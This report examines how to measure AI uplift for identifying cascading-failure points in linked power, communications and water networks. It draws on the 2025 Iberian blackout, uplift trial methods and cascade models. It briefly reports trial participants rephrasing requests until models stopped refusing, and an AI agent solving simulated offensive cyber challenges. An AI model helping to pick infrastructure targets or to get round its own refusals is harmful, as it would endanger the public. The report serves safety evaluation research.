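# Measuring AI uplift for finding cascading failure points in interdependent infrastructure

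## What are cascading failures, interdependent infrastructure and AI uplift?

A cascading failure is a failure that causes further failures. It may stay inside one network, as when one power station shuts down and the disturbance shuts down the next, or spread to others, as when a power cut disrupts mobile phone service. Electricity, communications, water and transport depend on one another, so a large power cut usually disrupts the rest. Engineers have studied such failures for decades, mostly to prevent them. A newer question is how much an AI system would help someone who wanted to start a cascade work out where to start it. This kind of help is usually called uplift.

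The Iberian blackout of April 2025, the largest recent cascade, was an accident by all official accounts. It is also unusually well documented.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down completely. A small area of south-west France had a very brief disruption, and the rest of the continent was barely affected. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, published by ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, describes it as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years. It summarises the official investigation by a panel of 49 experts, which attributed the blackout to many interacting factors that ended in a cascade of generators disconnecting from the grid. The Spanish government's own inquiry, reported in La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025),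 described a chain reaction in which each plant that disconnected caused the next to disconnect, and found no evidence of a cyberattack.

The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout cut power to between 55 and 60 million people. The higher figure comes from Heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, counted about 55 million residents in the 22 adjoining regions they studied, which is probably the better figure because the blackout was total on the mainland.

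The cut lasted about ten hours for most people, and the Portuguese energy regulator's average is also ten hours per customer, as reported in The Portugal Brief's *Each Electricity Customer Lost About 10 Hours to the 2025 Blackout* (2026). Restoration times varied widely, however. Some parts of Spain had power again at around 17:00, but the country had only 55% of its supply back at 22:55, according to *Blackout in Spain*, a study of the emergency medical services. Konstantinoudis and Riou report that 99% of Spanish demand was met by 07:00 the next morning and that restoration was complete at 11:00, while in Portugal about half the population had power by late evening and the rest got it back in the early hours. The Spanish committee's full report, which La Moncloa published, puts the end of the restoration phase later, at 14:36 on 29 April.

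Mobile networks failed more slowly than the power supply because many sites have batteries and some have generators. In *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, Kehoe (2025) used signal data from people's handsets to track the decline of the Portuguese networks. Before the blackout, fewer than 0.1% of users had no service. The share rose to over 10% within two hours and peaked that evening at more than one in three, with over 60% cut off in the worst-affected areas. Meanwhile, load on the surviving sites increased because home internet had failed with the mains power and people had switched to mobile. At its worst moment, the operator with the deepest battery reserves had just over 16% of its subscribers without service. The worst-hit operator had more than 90% without service, and its network remained severely impaired for over a day. Kehoe attributes the difference mostly to backup power, along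 with a likely failure in the core of the worst-hit network. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported the communications regulator's finding that callers on fixed lines had severe trouble reaching the emergency number, although calls still went through wherever at least one mobile network was working.

Review Energy's *Portugal’s critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery* gives the transport figures that Portuguese regulators sent to their government: 348 cancelled flights at Lisbon's airport, affecting 66,000 passengers, and 93 trains stopped on the railways and metros. More trains would have stopped on an ordinary day, because a rail strike was already under way. The transport infrastructure was undamaged, and air traffic control kept working.

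The effects on water are less well documented. Bluefield Research's *Spain’s Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) described supply interruptions and pressure losses at urban and rural utilities, with recovery times that depended on their backup systems. One Spanish municipality's log records that by 14:00, less than an hour and a half into the blackout, generators at essential buildings were running short of fuel. Officials took until 14:30 to find two petrol stations that could still serve them, both of which were running on their own generators. At 14:45 the water company told the municipality which areas had no drinking water because the pumps that lifted it there had stopped.

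Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, half of them from the kind of fumes or fires that improvised heating, lighting or power can cause. Konstantinoudis and Riou looked for deaths that nobody had attributed to it. They trained a statistical model on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, used it to predict how many people would have died that week without the blackout, and compared the prediction with the actual count. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the two days after (95% credible interval 28 to 300). They found no clear excess in Portugal. Over the whole week, the Spanish excess is not distinguishable from zero, possibly because some of those who died were very frail and would have died within days anyway. The true toll is probably well above eight, but how far above is uncertain.

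### Dependency and interdependency

After the blackout, Spain's markets and competition regulator, CNMC (2026), made recommendations for the grid and for gas, motor fuel, rail, telecommunications and broadcasting, because all of them need electricity. Engineers call a one-way need a dependency and a two-way need an interdependency. For example, a phone network needs power, and a grid control room needs data lines to monitor and control its equipment.

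Most of the dependencies that the regulators and Kehoe documented for 28 April were one-way. The mobile networks went down after the grid did and came back region by region as it recovered. But the municipality's log contains a small loop, because its generators needed fuel and most petrol stations needed electricity to pump it. Loops make a failure harder to undo. If engineers need working phones to restart a grid, and the phones need the grid, the engineers can comfortably take only as long as the batteries at the phone masts last.

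The standard vocabulary for these links comes from *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). The paper cites the 1998 failure of a telecommunications satellite and California's prolonged power crisis as evidence that problems in one infrastructure spread to others. It distinguishes four kinds of interdependency.

A physical interdependency exists where each network needs something material that the other produces. For example, a waterworks needs electricity for its pumps, and many power stations need water for cooling. In a cyber interdependency, a network needs information carried over a communications network. A shop's card terminal cannot take a payment when its data connection drops, even if it has power. A geographic interdependency arises when parts of different networks are close together. If a water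 main and a telephone cable lie under the same street, a burst main can flood the cable, even if neither network needs the other to operate. Logical interdependency covers all other links, which mostly involve human decisions, rules and markets. When a strike stops the trains, commuters drive instead and the roads jam.

The rush to mobile phones on 28 April was at least partly a logical interdependency, because the extra traffic on the masts came from people who chose to use their phones when their home internet failed. No engineering diagram would show that link. Maps and diagrams show physical and geographic links better than habits, contracts or software settings, which puts anyone studying a network from outside at a disadvantage, whatever their intent.

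### Cascades and common causes

Several networks can fail on the same day without a cascade if one event breaks each of them directly. This is called a common-cause failure. Storm Kristin, which struck Portugal on 28 January 2026, nine months after the blackout, is an example. Lisboeta News' *Restoration of communications 'remains complex'* reported that the communications regulator said the two situations were not comparable, because the storm had destroyed infrastructure, and expected repairs to take a few days longer than after the blackout. The two events would have looked much the same to a customer without phone service. APDA, a Portuguese water-industry association, quoted a member of the water regulator's staff who said both events had exposed the water sector's vulnerability.

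One way to tell a cascade from a common-cause failure is to ask whether preventing the earlier failure would have prevented the later one. Had the Iberian grid stayed up, the phone masts would have kept working, and most did work again once they had power. Restoring power after a storm doesn't fix a mast that the wind has knocked down. Many disasters mix the two, since the same wind can knock over one mast and bring down the power line that feeds another. The four kinds of interdependency match this distinction fairly well. Physical and cyber links carry cascades, whereas geographic closeness mainly exposes networks to common causes.

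The distinction matters for the question about attackers because a common cause does damage roughly in proportion to what it physically hits, while a cascade can do harm far out of proportion to the loss that began it. How much harm a cascade does depends on the links between the parts and the state of the network at that moment. Engineers and security analysts look for chokepoints, the parts of a network whose loss would cause disproportionate disruption. Finding a chokepoint is largely a problem of analysis, so it is reasonable to ask whether AI helps. How reliably anyone can find one depends on how well models of cascades predict real cascades.

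### Uplift and capability

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve that is due to having an AI system, compared with the same person using other available means. What the person could achieve without the AI system is the baseline, and it includes search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. If the measure of achievement is the chance of completing some task, then

uplift = (chance of success with the AI system) − (chance of success at baseline).

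Uplift can differ greatly from the model's own capability. In an invented example, a model working alone solves 90% of a set of grid-analysis problems. Power engineers solve 88% with their usual software and 91% when they also have the model, an uplift of three percentage points. People with no training solve 10% of the same problems with a search engine and 45% with the model, an uplift of 35 points. Uplift can also be negative, if people trust a confident wrong answer from the model over a method that would have worked.

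For infrastructure, the baseline can be high. Grid operators routinely run contingency analysis, which checks whether a grid would still work after losing one or more of its parts, and they had software for this long before language models existed. A model that can do the same check only matches a tool that a trained engineer already has. Someone who could never have set up that software or understood its output might gain much more. A test score for the model alone doesn't show which case applies. Uplift trials aim to find out by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

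The definition still applies when a person hands the whole task to an AI agent, because the comparison is with what that person would have managed without it. It also applies regardless of motive, so a grid planner who uses AI to find the weak points that most need reinforcing gets uplift in the same sense as an attacker.

### Target choice, access and damage

An attacker who wanted to cause a large cascade would need to choose a target whose failure would spread, gain access to it, and do damage that operators could not undo by simply switching things back on. Access might be physical or through operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

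The Iberian blackout helps to show why these are separate problems. It reached every part of two mainland grids but caused little lasting damage. Spain had nearly all of its demand back within 19 hours, presumably because most of the plants had disconnected and not broken. In the inquiry that La Moncloa described, more than 75 people looked for signs of a cyberattack, and they found vulnerabilities and misconfigured security measures that could expose systems in future. Such weaknesses affect how easily an attacker could gain access, but a list of them doesn't show whether a failure at any of those points would spread.

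This report covers the choice of targets, whereas most published tests of AI in this area cover access and damage, such as whether a model can break into a simulated network or interfere with simulated industrial controllers. No public study appears to have measured how much AI helps a person find the points where a cascade between networks would begin, so any estimate has to be inferred from related work.

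The blackout offers one clue about how hard it is to choose targets without AI. The European panel had data from the grid operators themselves, more than 300 gigabytes according to Heise, but didn't publish its findings on root causes until March 2026, almost eleven months after the event. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind. The Spanish committee complained of contradictory and incomplete data and never received some of the information it wanted. If specialists with privileged access need that long to explain a cascade that has already happened, an outsider with public information would presumably find it hard to predict one. This inference is loose, however, because an inquiry has to get the whole sequence right, while an attacker could make do with a rough idea of where a network is weak and be wrong about most of the details.

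## How is uplift measured, and against what baseline?

Uplift is the difference between how well a person does a task with an AI system and without it. Researchers measure it by comparing groups, because someone who has already solved a problem unaided will be quicker on a second attempt, whatever tools they have. In a randomised controlled trial, they recruit similar people, set them all the same tasks, and randomly choose half of them to have access to the AI system. The other half is the control group. If the groups are large enough, random assignment spreads skill, patience and prior knowledge about evenly between them, so a sizeable difference in results is probably due to the AI. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used this design in a pilot study of 500 people doing ordinary work tasks.

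Comparisons are weaker when people choose their own group. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams worked on the same 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams had a significantly higher completion rate. But teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that did may have been better hackers to begin with. Although the contest was far larger than most uplift trials, its results can't separate the effect of AI from existing differences between the teams.

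Randomisation doesn't solve every problem in measuring uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies or were running them, mostly randomised trials with a median of 110 participants. One common worry was cheating, since a participant who is supposed to use only a search engine can open a chatbot on a phone. Another was that the AI can change during the study. One interviewee's team noticed the same model refusing more requests than it had when they designed the experiment. Participants also know whether they have the AI, so some of the measured effect may come from their expectations. Students and professionals also have to stand in for real attackers, who don't volunteer for trials.

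The interviewees also warned against reading too much into a null result. To keep a study manageable, researchers test only one route to the harmful outcome. If AI doesn't help on that route, it may still help on others.

### RAND's trial of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The published trial closest to infrastructure is one that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for UK AISI. It tested how much AI helps people break into computer systems, not how much it helps them choose targets. The trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), recruited 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026, some novices and others with technical backgrounds. They worked through three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete simulated attack. Half had access to leading AI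 models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the other half had none.

AI's effects on completing a whole chain were mostly not statistically significant at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This fits other research in which AI tends to help weaker performers most, but Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence limited.

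Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave them enough basic skill or encouragement to get started and keep going.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither result was statistically significant. The participants who finished are also no longer a random sample. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would make the AI group look slower, and the figures would understate how much AI speeds people up.

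Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. That is the right measure for someone using a commercial product, but it probably underestimates how much the same models could help someone who had a version without safeguards.

All of these models are several generations old. Participants also used them as chatbots, asking questions and doing the work themselves. Current systems can do much of that work on their own, so the trial is better evidence about how to measure uplift than about how much uplift current systems provide.

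### Sample size and missed effects

An effect of 18 points sounds large, and it can still be statistically insignificant. An example with otherwise invented numbers shows why. Suppose a trial has 78 people in each group, about as many as RAND's, and that 30% succeed without AI and 48% with it. The estimated uplift is 18 points. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, is

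√(0.30 × 0.70 / 78 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 78) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 3 to 33 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the researchers report a significant effect. If they had only 39 people in each group, with the same success rates, the estimated uplift would be the same, but the standard error would rise to 10.9 points and the interval would run from about −3 to 39. The researchers would then report no significant effect, because the interval would include zero.

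If a trial has 78 participants in each group, splitting them evenly into novices and experts also leaves groups of 39. Results for subgroups, including RAND's comparison of 18 points with 5, are therefore much less certain than the total number of participants suggests.

If the true success rates were 30% and 48%, a trial with 39 people per group would find a significant effect only about 38% of the time, and one with 78 per group about 65% of the time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, on the grounds that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. Here, that would take about 185 people per group. The paper also recommends that researchers who find nothing significant run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect big enough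 to worry about. The trial with 39 people per group would fail that test for any threshold below about 35 percentage points.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, are more worried about false findings. They would accept a new causal claim only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. Even the larger study in the example fails that standard. It is hard to follow both sets of advice with the sample sizes most researchers can afford. But both groups want estimates reported with their intervals, and a reader who sees that the uplift was probably between −3 and 39 points is unlikely to conclude that it was zero.

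*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difficulty with real data. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks, and 4 of the 77 with AI completed the core sequence, against 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen afterwards, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

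In one study, partial progress was more informative than overall completion. The study divided its tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group. A trial on finding weak points in a network could similarly score how much disruption a participant's choice would cause in a simulation, instead of marking it right or wrong. This would provide more information from each participant and give partial credit to people who got most of the way.

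### Red teaming, benchmarks and autonomous agents

Most safety testing of AI uses cheaper methods than trials. In red teaming, experts try to get a model to give dangerous help. If they succeed, they show that the help is available, at least to experts. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises usually end when the harmful answer appears, and rarely include anyone attempting the same thing with a search engine. Red teaming can find a problem that a trial with a fixed set of tasks would miss, but it doesn't measure how much the answer would help an attacker.

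Question benchmarks, which work like exams, are good for comparing models because anyone can rerun them on the day a new model comes out. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on hazardous chemistry and biology, partly with multiple-choice questions, and found that models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted misuse. They say they studied potential rather than realised harm, and they had no human comparison group. Some benchmarks do include human scores, but *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, a review of 115 such comparisons, found the usual methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims about whether humans or models perform better. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, add that even an accurate capability score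 doesn't measure whether attackers would adopt the tool or how much damage they could do with it.

How well benchmark scores predict uplift seems to depend heavily on the task. Models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks when Hong and colleagues found that AI had little effect in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies used models from the same period. Much of the difference is probably because laboratory tasks require manual skill as well as correct answers. In Hong's study, participants both with and without AI rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

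Looking for chokepoints is done at a computer, so the computer-based result is probably the better guide to that part of an attack, although Zhang's tests covered biology rather than network analysis and several were multiple-choice. Models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the results worse. Someone who learned to let the model work without interfering would have gained more than the trial measured.

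Tests of autonomous agents show what a person could delegate to AI. For example, UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models that attacked simulated networks with no human participants. To estimate uplift from such a test, researchers also need to know the person's baseline and whether they could set up the agent and recognise a good result.

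In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the challenges from RAND's trial, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had eight hours, and almost none finished the harder chains. If a novice could get the same results from the agent, the uplift on those chains would be close to 100 percentage points, whereas the trial had found almost none a few months earlier.

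That is an inference, since RAND's own researchers ran the agent and no novices took part. But they gave it little guidance and stepped in mainly when a process hung, so I expect many novices could do the same. The larger caveat is that nobody was defending the systems. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test against undefended systems doesn't measure.

### Absolute and relative uplift

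In the example above, success rose from 30% to 48%, which is an absolute uplift of 18 percentage points and a relative uplift (the ratio of the two rates) of 1.6. The two measures can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders. A rise from 1% to 3% has a ratio of 3 but a gain of only 2 points, while a rise from 50% to 62% has a ratio of only 1.24 but a gain of 12 points. For a fixed number of attempts, a government can use the absolute figure to work out how many more would succeed with AI. The ratio is useful when nobody knows the true rate of success outside the laboratory but there is reason to think that AI would multiply it by about the same factor. Readers can calculate either measure if a study reports both success rates.

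Two frameworks published in 2026 disagree on how to measure uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the main measure of harmful capability uplift, their term for uplift in the ability to cause harm. They want every study to test people using their usual tools without the AI, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Testing the AI alone shows whether people add anything to the model's answers or merely pass them on.

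Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 between success rates with and without AI as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, but if 30% of people succeed at baseline, the ratio can't exceed 3.3 even if everyone succeeds with AI. The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds at baseline, which they treat as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. That makes sense if the true baseline is zero, but a small control group can't establish that. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of 39 would still record no successes about one time in seven. A single success in the AI group would then trigger the framework's most serious warning.

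They also suggest predicting uplift for new models from benchmark scores, so that researchers needn't run a trial for every release. There is little data yet to base such predictions on. Of the nine public evaluations they list, four give no sample size and only one has public data. Eight concern chemical, biological or similar weapons, and the ninth is a cybersecurity exercise.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) instead measures uplift as an absolute difference. The framework, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, is meant to determine whether a model has crossed a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has said it will act. Before a study begins, the framework defines who counts as a non-expert, what a plan must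 cover, and how large an improvement counts as material.

In one study, 527 teams of non-experts wrote plans, and specialists graded them without knowing which teams had used the model. Some teams had only a search engine, and some had the model from the start. Others wrote their plans without the model on one day and revised them with it on another. This let the researchers separate generative uplift, where the model helps to create a plan, from revisionist uplift, where it helps to improve one. For both kinds, an effect counts as material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale.

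The model's instruction reached expert level in between 19% (biology) and 69% (chemistry) of the graded work across the four fields, but only the radiological plans met the test for material uplift. This is the clearest published demonstration that a capable model may give its users little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Amazon then changed the model, and it fell back below the thresholds when retested.

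No group in the study revised its plans without the model, so some of the revisionist uplift may come from having a second day to work on them. The framework also flags a model only if both kinds of uplift are significant after a strict correction for testing many measures at once, so a model that passes Gupta's test may still provide some uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against this kind of correction because it can hide real risks.

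Much of this would apply to an infrastructure study. Researchers could fix the threshold in advance, grade the answers without knowing who had AI, and include an AI-alone condition. Testing creation and revision separately would also be useful, since someone who already has a list of suspected weak points may gain a different amount from AI than someone starting without one.

Other parts of the study design would need replacing. Gupta and colleagues left out skilled participants because experts could already plan an attack, and the policies they were testing concern people who could not. For infrastructure, making a skilled engineer much faster might matter as much as making a novice capable. A search engine would also be too weak a baseline for engineers who already use contingency-analysis software. The graders had to guess whether a plan would work because nobody could ethically carry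 one out. A study of networks would have an advantage here because it could run each participant's answer through a simulation of an invented network, though the scores would only be as accurate as the simulation.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the control group in the earlier example had a search engine and ordinary grid-analysis software, and 30% of them succeeded. Perhaps only 12% would have succeeded with the search engine alone, and 42% with the software and last year's AI model. The new model's users succeed 48% of the time, so the uplift is 36 points over the search engine alone, 18 over the search engine and software, and 6 over the software and last year's model.

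Each of these baselines is valid. The 36-point figure measures what AI adds for someone who would never have found or learned the software. A developer needs the 6-point figure to decide whether releasing this particular model makes much difference, given what people can already use. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of company safety policies shows that Meta includes existing AI in the baseline, along with textbooks and the internet, whereas their own study used a search engine. Kelly and colleagues found that the meaning of "uplift" also varies, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model to the next. Two companies could therefore report very different figures for equally useful models.

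A baseline that includes the latest AI rises every year. Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, which is what the comparison group in one study has, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing results across studies and over time. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem if the baseline moves with each release. For example, three successive models might raise success from 30% to 36%, then to 42%, then to 48%. Each adds only 6 points, which a trial with 78 people per group would usually miss, but together they add 18. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline, such as a search engine and standard software with no AI, would show the total increase.

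The question of what attackers could get anyway predates language models. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies took some maps and other geographic data offline in case terrorists used them to pick targets. RAND examined whether the data gave attackers anything they couldn't find elsewhere (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004, *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*). The researchers first considered what an attacker would need to know, then surveyed what was available. They searched 465 federal sources and picked out the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. They also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government to see whether the same information was available there.

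Baker and colleagues asked whether each federal geospatial dataset would be useful to an attacker, whether the information was available elsewhere, and whether the security gained by withholding it would outweigh the loss to its other users. Fewer than 6% of the datasets looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to replace. None was essential to an attack. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that four were both useful and unique, and that the agencies had already withdrawn all four. Baker and colleagues did not rule out that an attacker could exploit public data, then or in future.

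The RAND study's test of uniqueness is the same idea as a baseline. A dataset that duplicates a street map adds nothing for someone who has the map, just as an AI answer that duplicates the first search result adds little for someone who would have run the search. But the study compared sources of information and did not measure what people managed to do with them. A person may not find a public fact, understand it or connect it with another fact in a different document. An AI system could provide a lot of uplift by doing that work, without revealing anything secret. Rating datasets individually would tend to miss this, and the survey is also more than twenty years old.

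Baker and colleagues also found that information for choosing and locating a target was abundant, while the detail needed to plan an attack on it, such as its internal layout and current security, was scarce. AI might still add to the choice of targets, because maps of site locations seldom show whether a site's failure would spread.

Researchers therefore have to decide how much information to give participants. For one task in Zhang's study, the researchers gave the novices the published paper on which the task was based. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the measured uplift, because finding the paper was part of the difficulty. A study of chokepoints that gave everyone a complete description of an invented network would likewise measure only how much AI helps with analysis. It would not measure help with assembling the description from scattered sources, which may be the harder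 part for an outsider.

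## How are cascades modelled, and how well do the models predict real ones?

Researchers can't cause large blackouts as experiments, so they study cascades through models and records of past failures. Some models contain only a map of which parts connect to which. Others also calculate how much power or water flows along each connection. Statistical models have no map and describe how often one failure has led to another. The choice of model matters because the same network can appear to have different weak points in different models.

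### Connections, flows and outage records

A connection-based, or topological, model represents a network as nodes, such as substations, joined by links, such as power lines. Failures spread by a simple rule, for example that a node fails once a certain share of its neighbours have failed. These models need little data and often have exact solutions.

When a power line disconnects, the power it carried shifts at once to all the other available routes, in proportions that depend on the physics of the whole network. This can overload a distant line. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) points out that many successive failures in a 1996 blackout in the western United States were hundreds of miles apart.

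Flow-based models reproduce this process in steps. The researcher removes one or more parts from a working grid, and the software recalculates the flow on every line. Overloaded lines disconnect, which changes the flows again. If the grid has split into separate pieces, generators in each piece adjust their output, and some customers lose supply wherever that isn't enough. The steps repeat until no line is overloaded, and the result is the amount of demand left without power. Models of water networks make similar calculations with pipes, pumps and pressures. Besides a map of the grid, the modeller needs the capacity of each line and the demand at each substation, which an outsider may not have.

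To build a statistical model, researchers group the line outages in a utility's log into cascades, putting together those that happened close together in time. They sort the outages in each cascade into generations, starting with the initial outages, then the outages that soon followed them, and so on. They then estimate how many further outages each outage leads to on average. Such a model can forecast how often large cascades will happen, but not where they will start.

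### How far failures spread on average

The simplest statistical model is a branching process, which also describes how epidemics grow. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. One initial failure then causes r failures in the next generation, r × r in the generation after that, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

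If each failure causes r further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of 5 failures when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9. An engineer who estimated 0.8 when the true value was 0.9 would forecast half the real number. The same error matters much less in a sturdier network, where raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the total only from 1.25 to 1.43. At r = 1, which engineers call criticality, the total grows without limit, and in practice a cascade can continue until there is little left to fail.

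Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If r is 0.8 and the number of further failures follows the simplest random pattern (a Poisson distribution), 45% of initial failures cause nothing else, even though the average cascade has five failures. A few very large cascades account for much of the average, so estimating r well requires a long record.

The model fits records from real grids quite closely. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) applied it to nine years of outages on about 200 lines. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) found that its forecasts of the total number of outages closely matched a utility's data. In the records used in *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017), r was 0.28, which gives about 1.4 outages for each initial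 one. In those records, 26% of events involved more than one outage and 0.7% involved ten or more. Cascading roughly doubled the chance of more than one outage and made more than five about ten times as likely.

An r of 0.28 is less safe than it sounds because r isn't constant. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found that propagation increases as a cascade progresses, presumably because each loss puts more strain on what remains. Suppose an initial failure causes 0.2 further failures on average, and each later failure causes 0.7. The expected total is 1.67 failures, the same as for a constant r of 0.4, but the expected number in the fifth generation after the first is almost five times as high. A model with a constant r can therefore get the average right and still badly underestimate the risk of long cascades.

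The same arithmetic shows why loops between networks matter. Suppose that each failure in a power grid or a communications network causes 0.6 further failures in its own network. On its own, each network then has an expected total of 2.5 failures per initial failure. If each failure also causes 0.2 failures in the other network, the expected total doubles to 5. If only the communications network depends on the grid, a grid failure leads to an expected total of 3.75 failures, of which 2.5 are still in the grid. So a one-way dependency adds to the damage, but only a loop brings the system closer to criticality. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) reports a similar effect inside a single simulated grid. The grid was closer to criticality when the analysis included how line outages, lost supply and isolated substations affect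 one another.

All of these figures are averages, and those from utility records cover ordinary outages. An attacker would look for an exception, a place where a failure spreads much further than usual, and would need a map to find one.

### Sudden collapse in linked networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known connection-based model of interdependent networks. The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A has one partner in B, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network.

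The model first removes some of A's nodes at random, which makes their partners in B fail. These failures break B into fragments. Nodes in the smaller fragments then fail, as do their partners in A, which fragments A further. Failures continue to spread between A and B until no more nodes fail.

A single network of this kind shrinks gradually as it loses nodes. The linked pair holds together up to a threshold and then collapses completely. If links within each network are random and each node has k of them on average, the pair survives only if the fraction of nodes left after the initial removal is above

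2.4554/k.

With four links per node, at least 61% of nodes must survive the initial removal, so the pair of networks collapses if more than 39% are removed. Just below that threshold, 31% of all nodes still work once the cascade ends. A single random network with four links per node keeps a connected core until about 75% of its nodes are removed.

Buldyrev and colleagues stress that losing a very small fraction of nodes can bring down both networks. In their model, this is true of sparse networks. A pair with 2.5 links per node collapses after losing 2% of its nodes. The national grid model that Korkali and colleagues used has only about 2.4 links per node. At that density, the formula in Buldyrev's model requires more than 100% of nodes to survive, so two random networks would have no working cluster even before anything failed. Real grids work partly because they aren't wired at random.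 The model shows that linked networks can collapse abruptly, but its thresholds can't be applied directly to real ones.

The effect of hubs, nodes with unusually many links, also depends on how the networks are connected to each other. Hubs make a single network more robust to random failures, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make linked networks less robust, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. In Korkali's simulations, however, the communications network was nearly a copy of the grid, so hubs were mostly paired with other hubs, and networks with hubs were again the most robust.

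### The Italian blackout of 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues cited the blackout that hit much of Italy on 28 September 2003 as a real example of such a cascade. By their account, power station shutdowns disabled parts of an internet communications network, which caused more power stations to shut down. They illustrated this with a map of the two networks, in which removing one power station sets off failures that pass back and forth between them.

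The locations on the map were real, but the researchers assumed the links between the networks, joining every internet server to the nearest power station. The map therefore shows what would happen under the model's rules, not what happened that night. Even so, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a longer treatment with the same title, attributes the blackout to the coupling of the two networks. A decade later, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) still cited the blackout as a case in which failures in other networks accelerated the failure of the grid.

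Korkali and colleagues disagree. They cite reports that communication failures prolonged the blackout by hampering the restoration of power, and they point out that prolonging a blackout is different from widening it. Grid operators don't rely on the public internet for control but have their own networks, mostly with battery backup. A substation that loses its link normally keeps running without central supervision.

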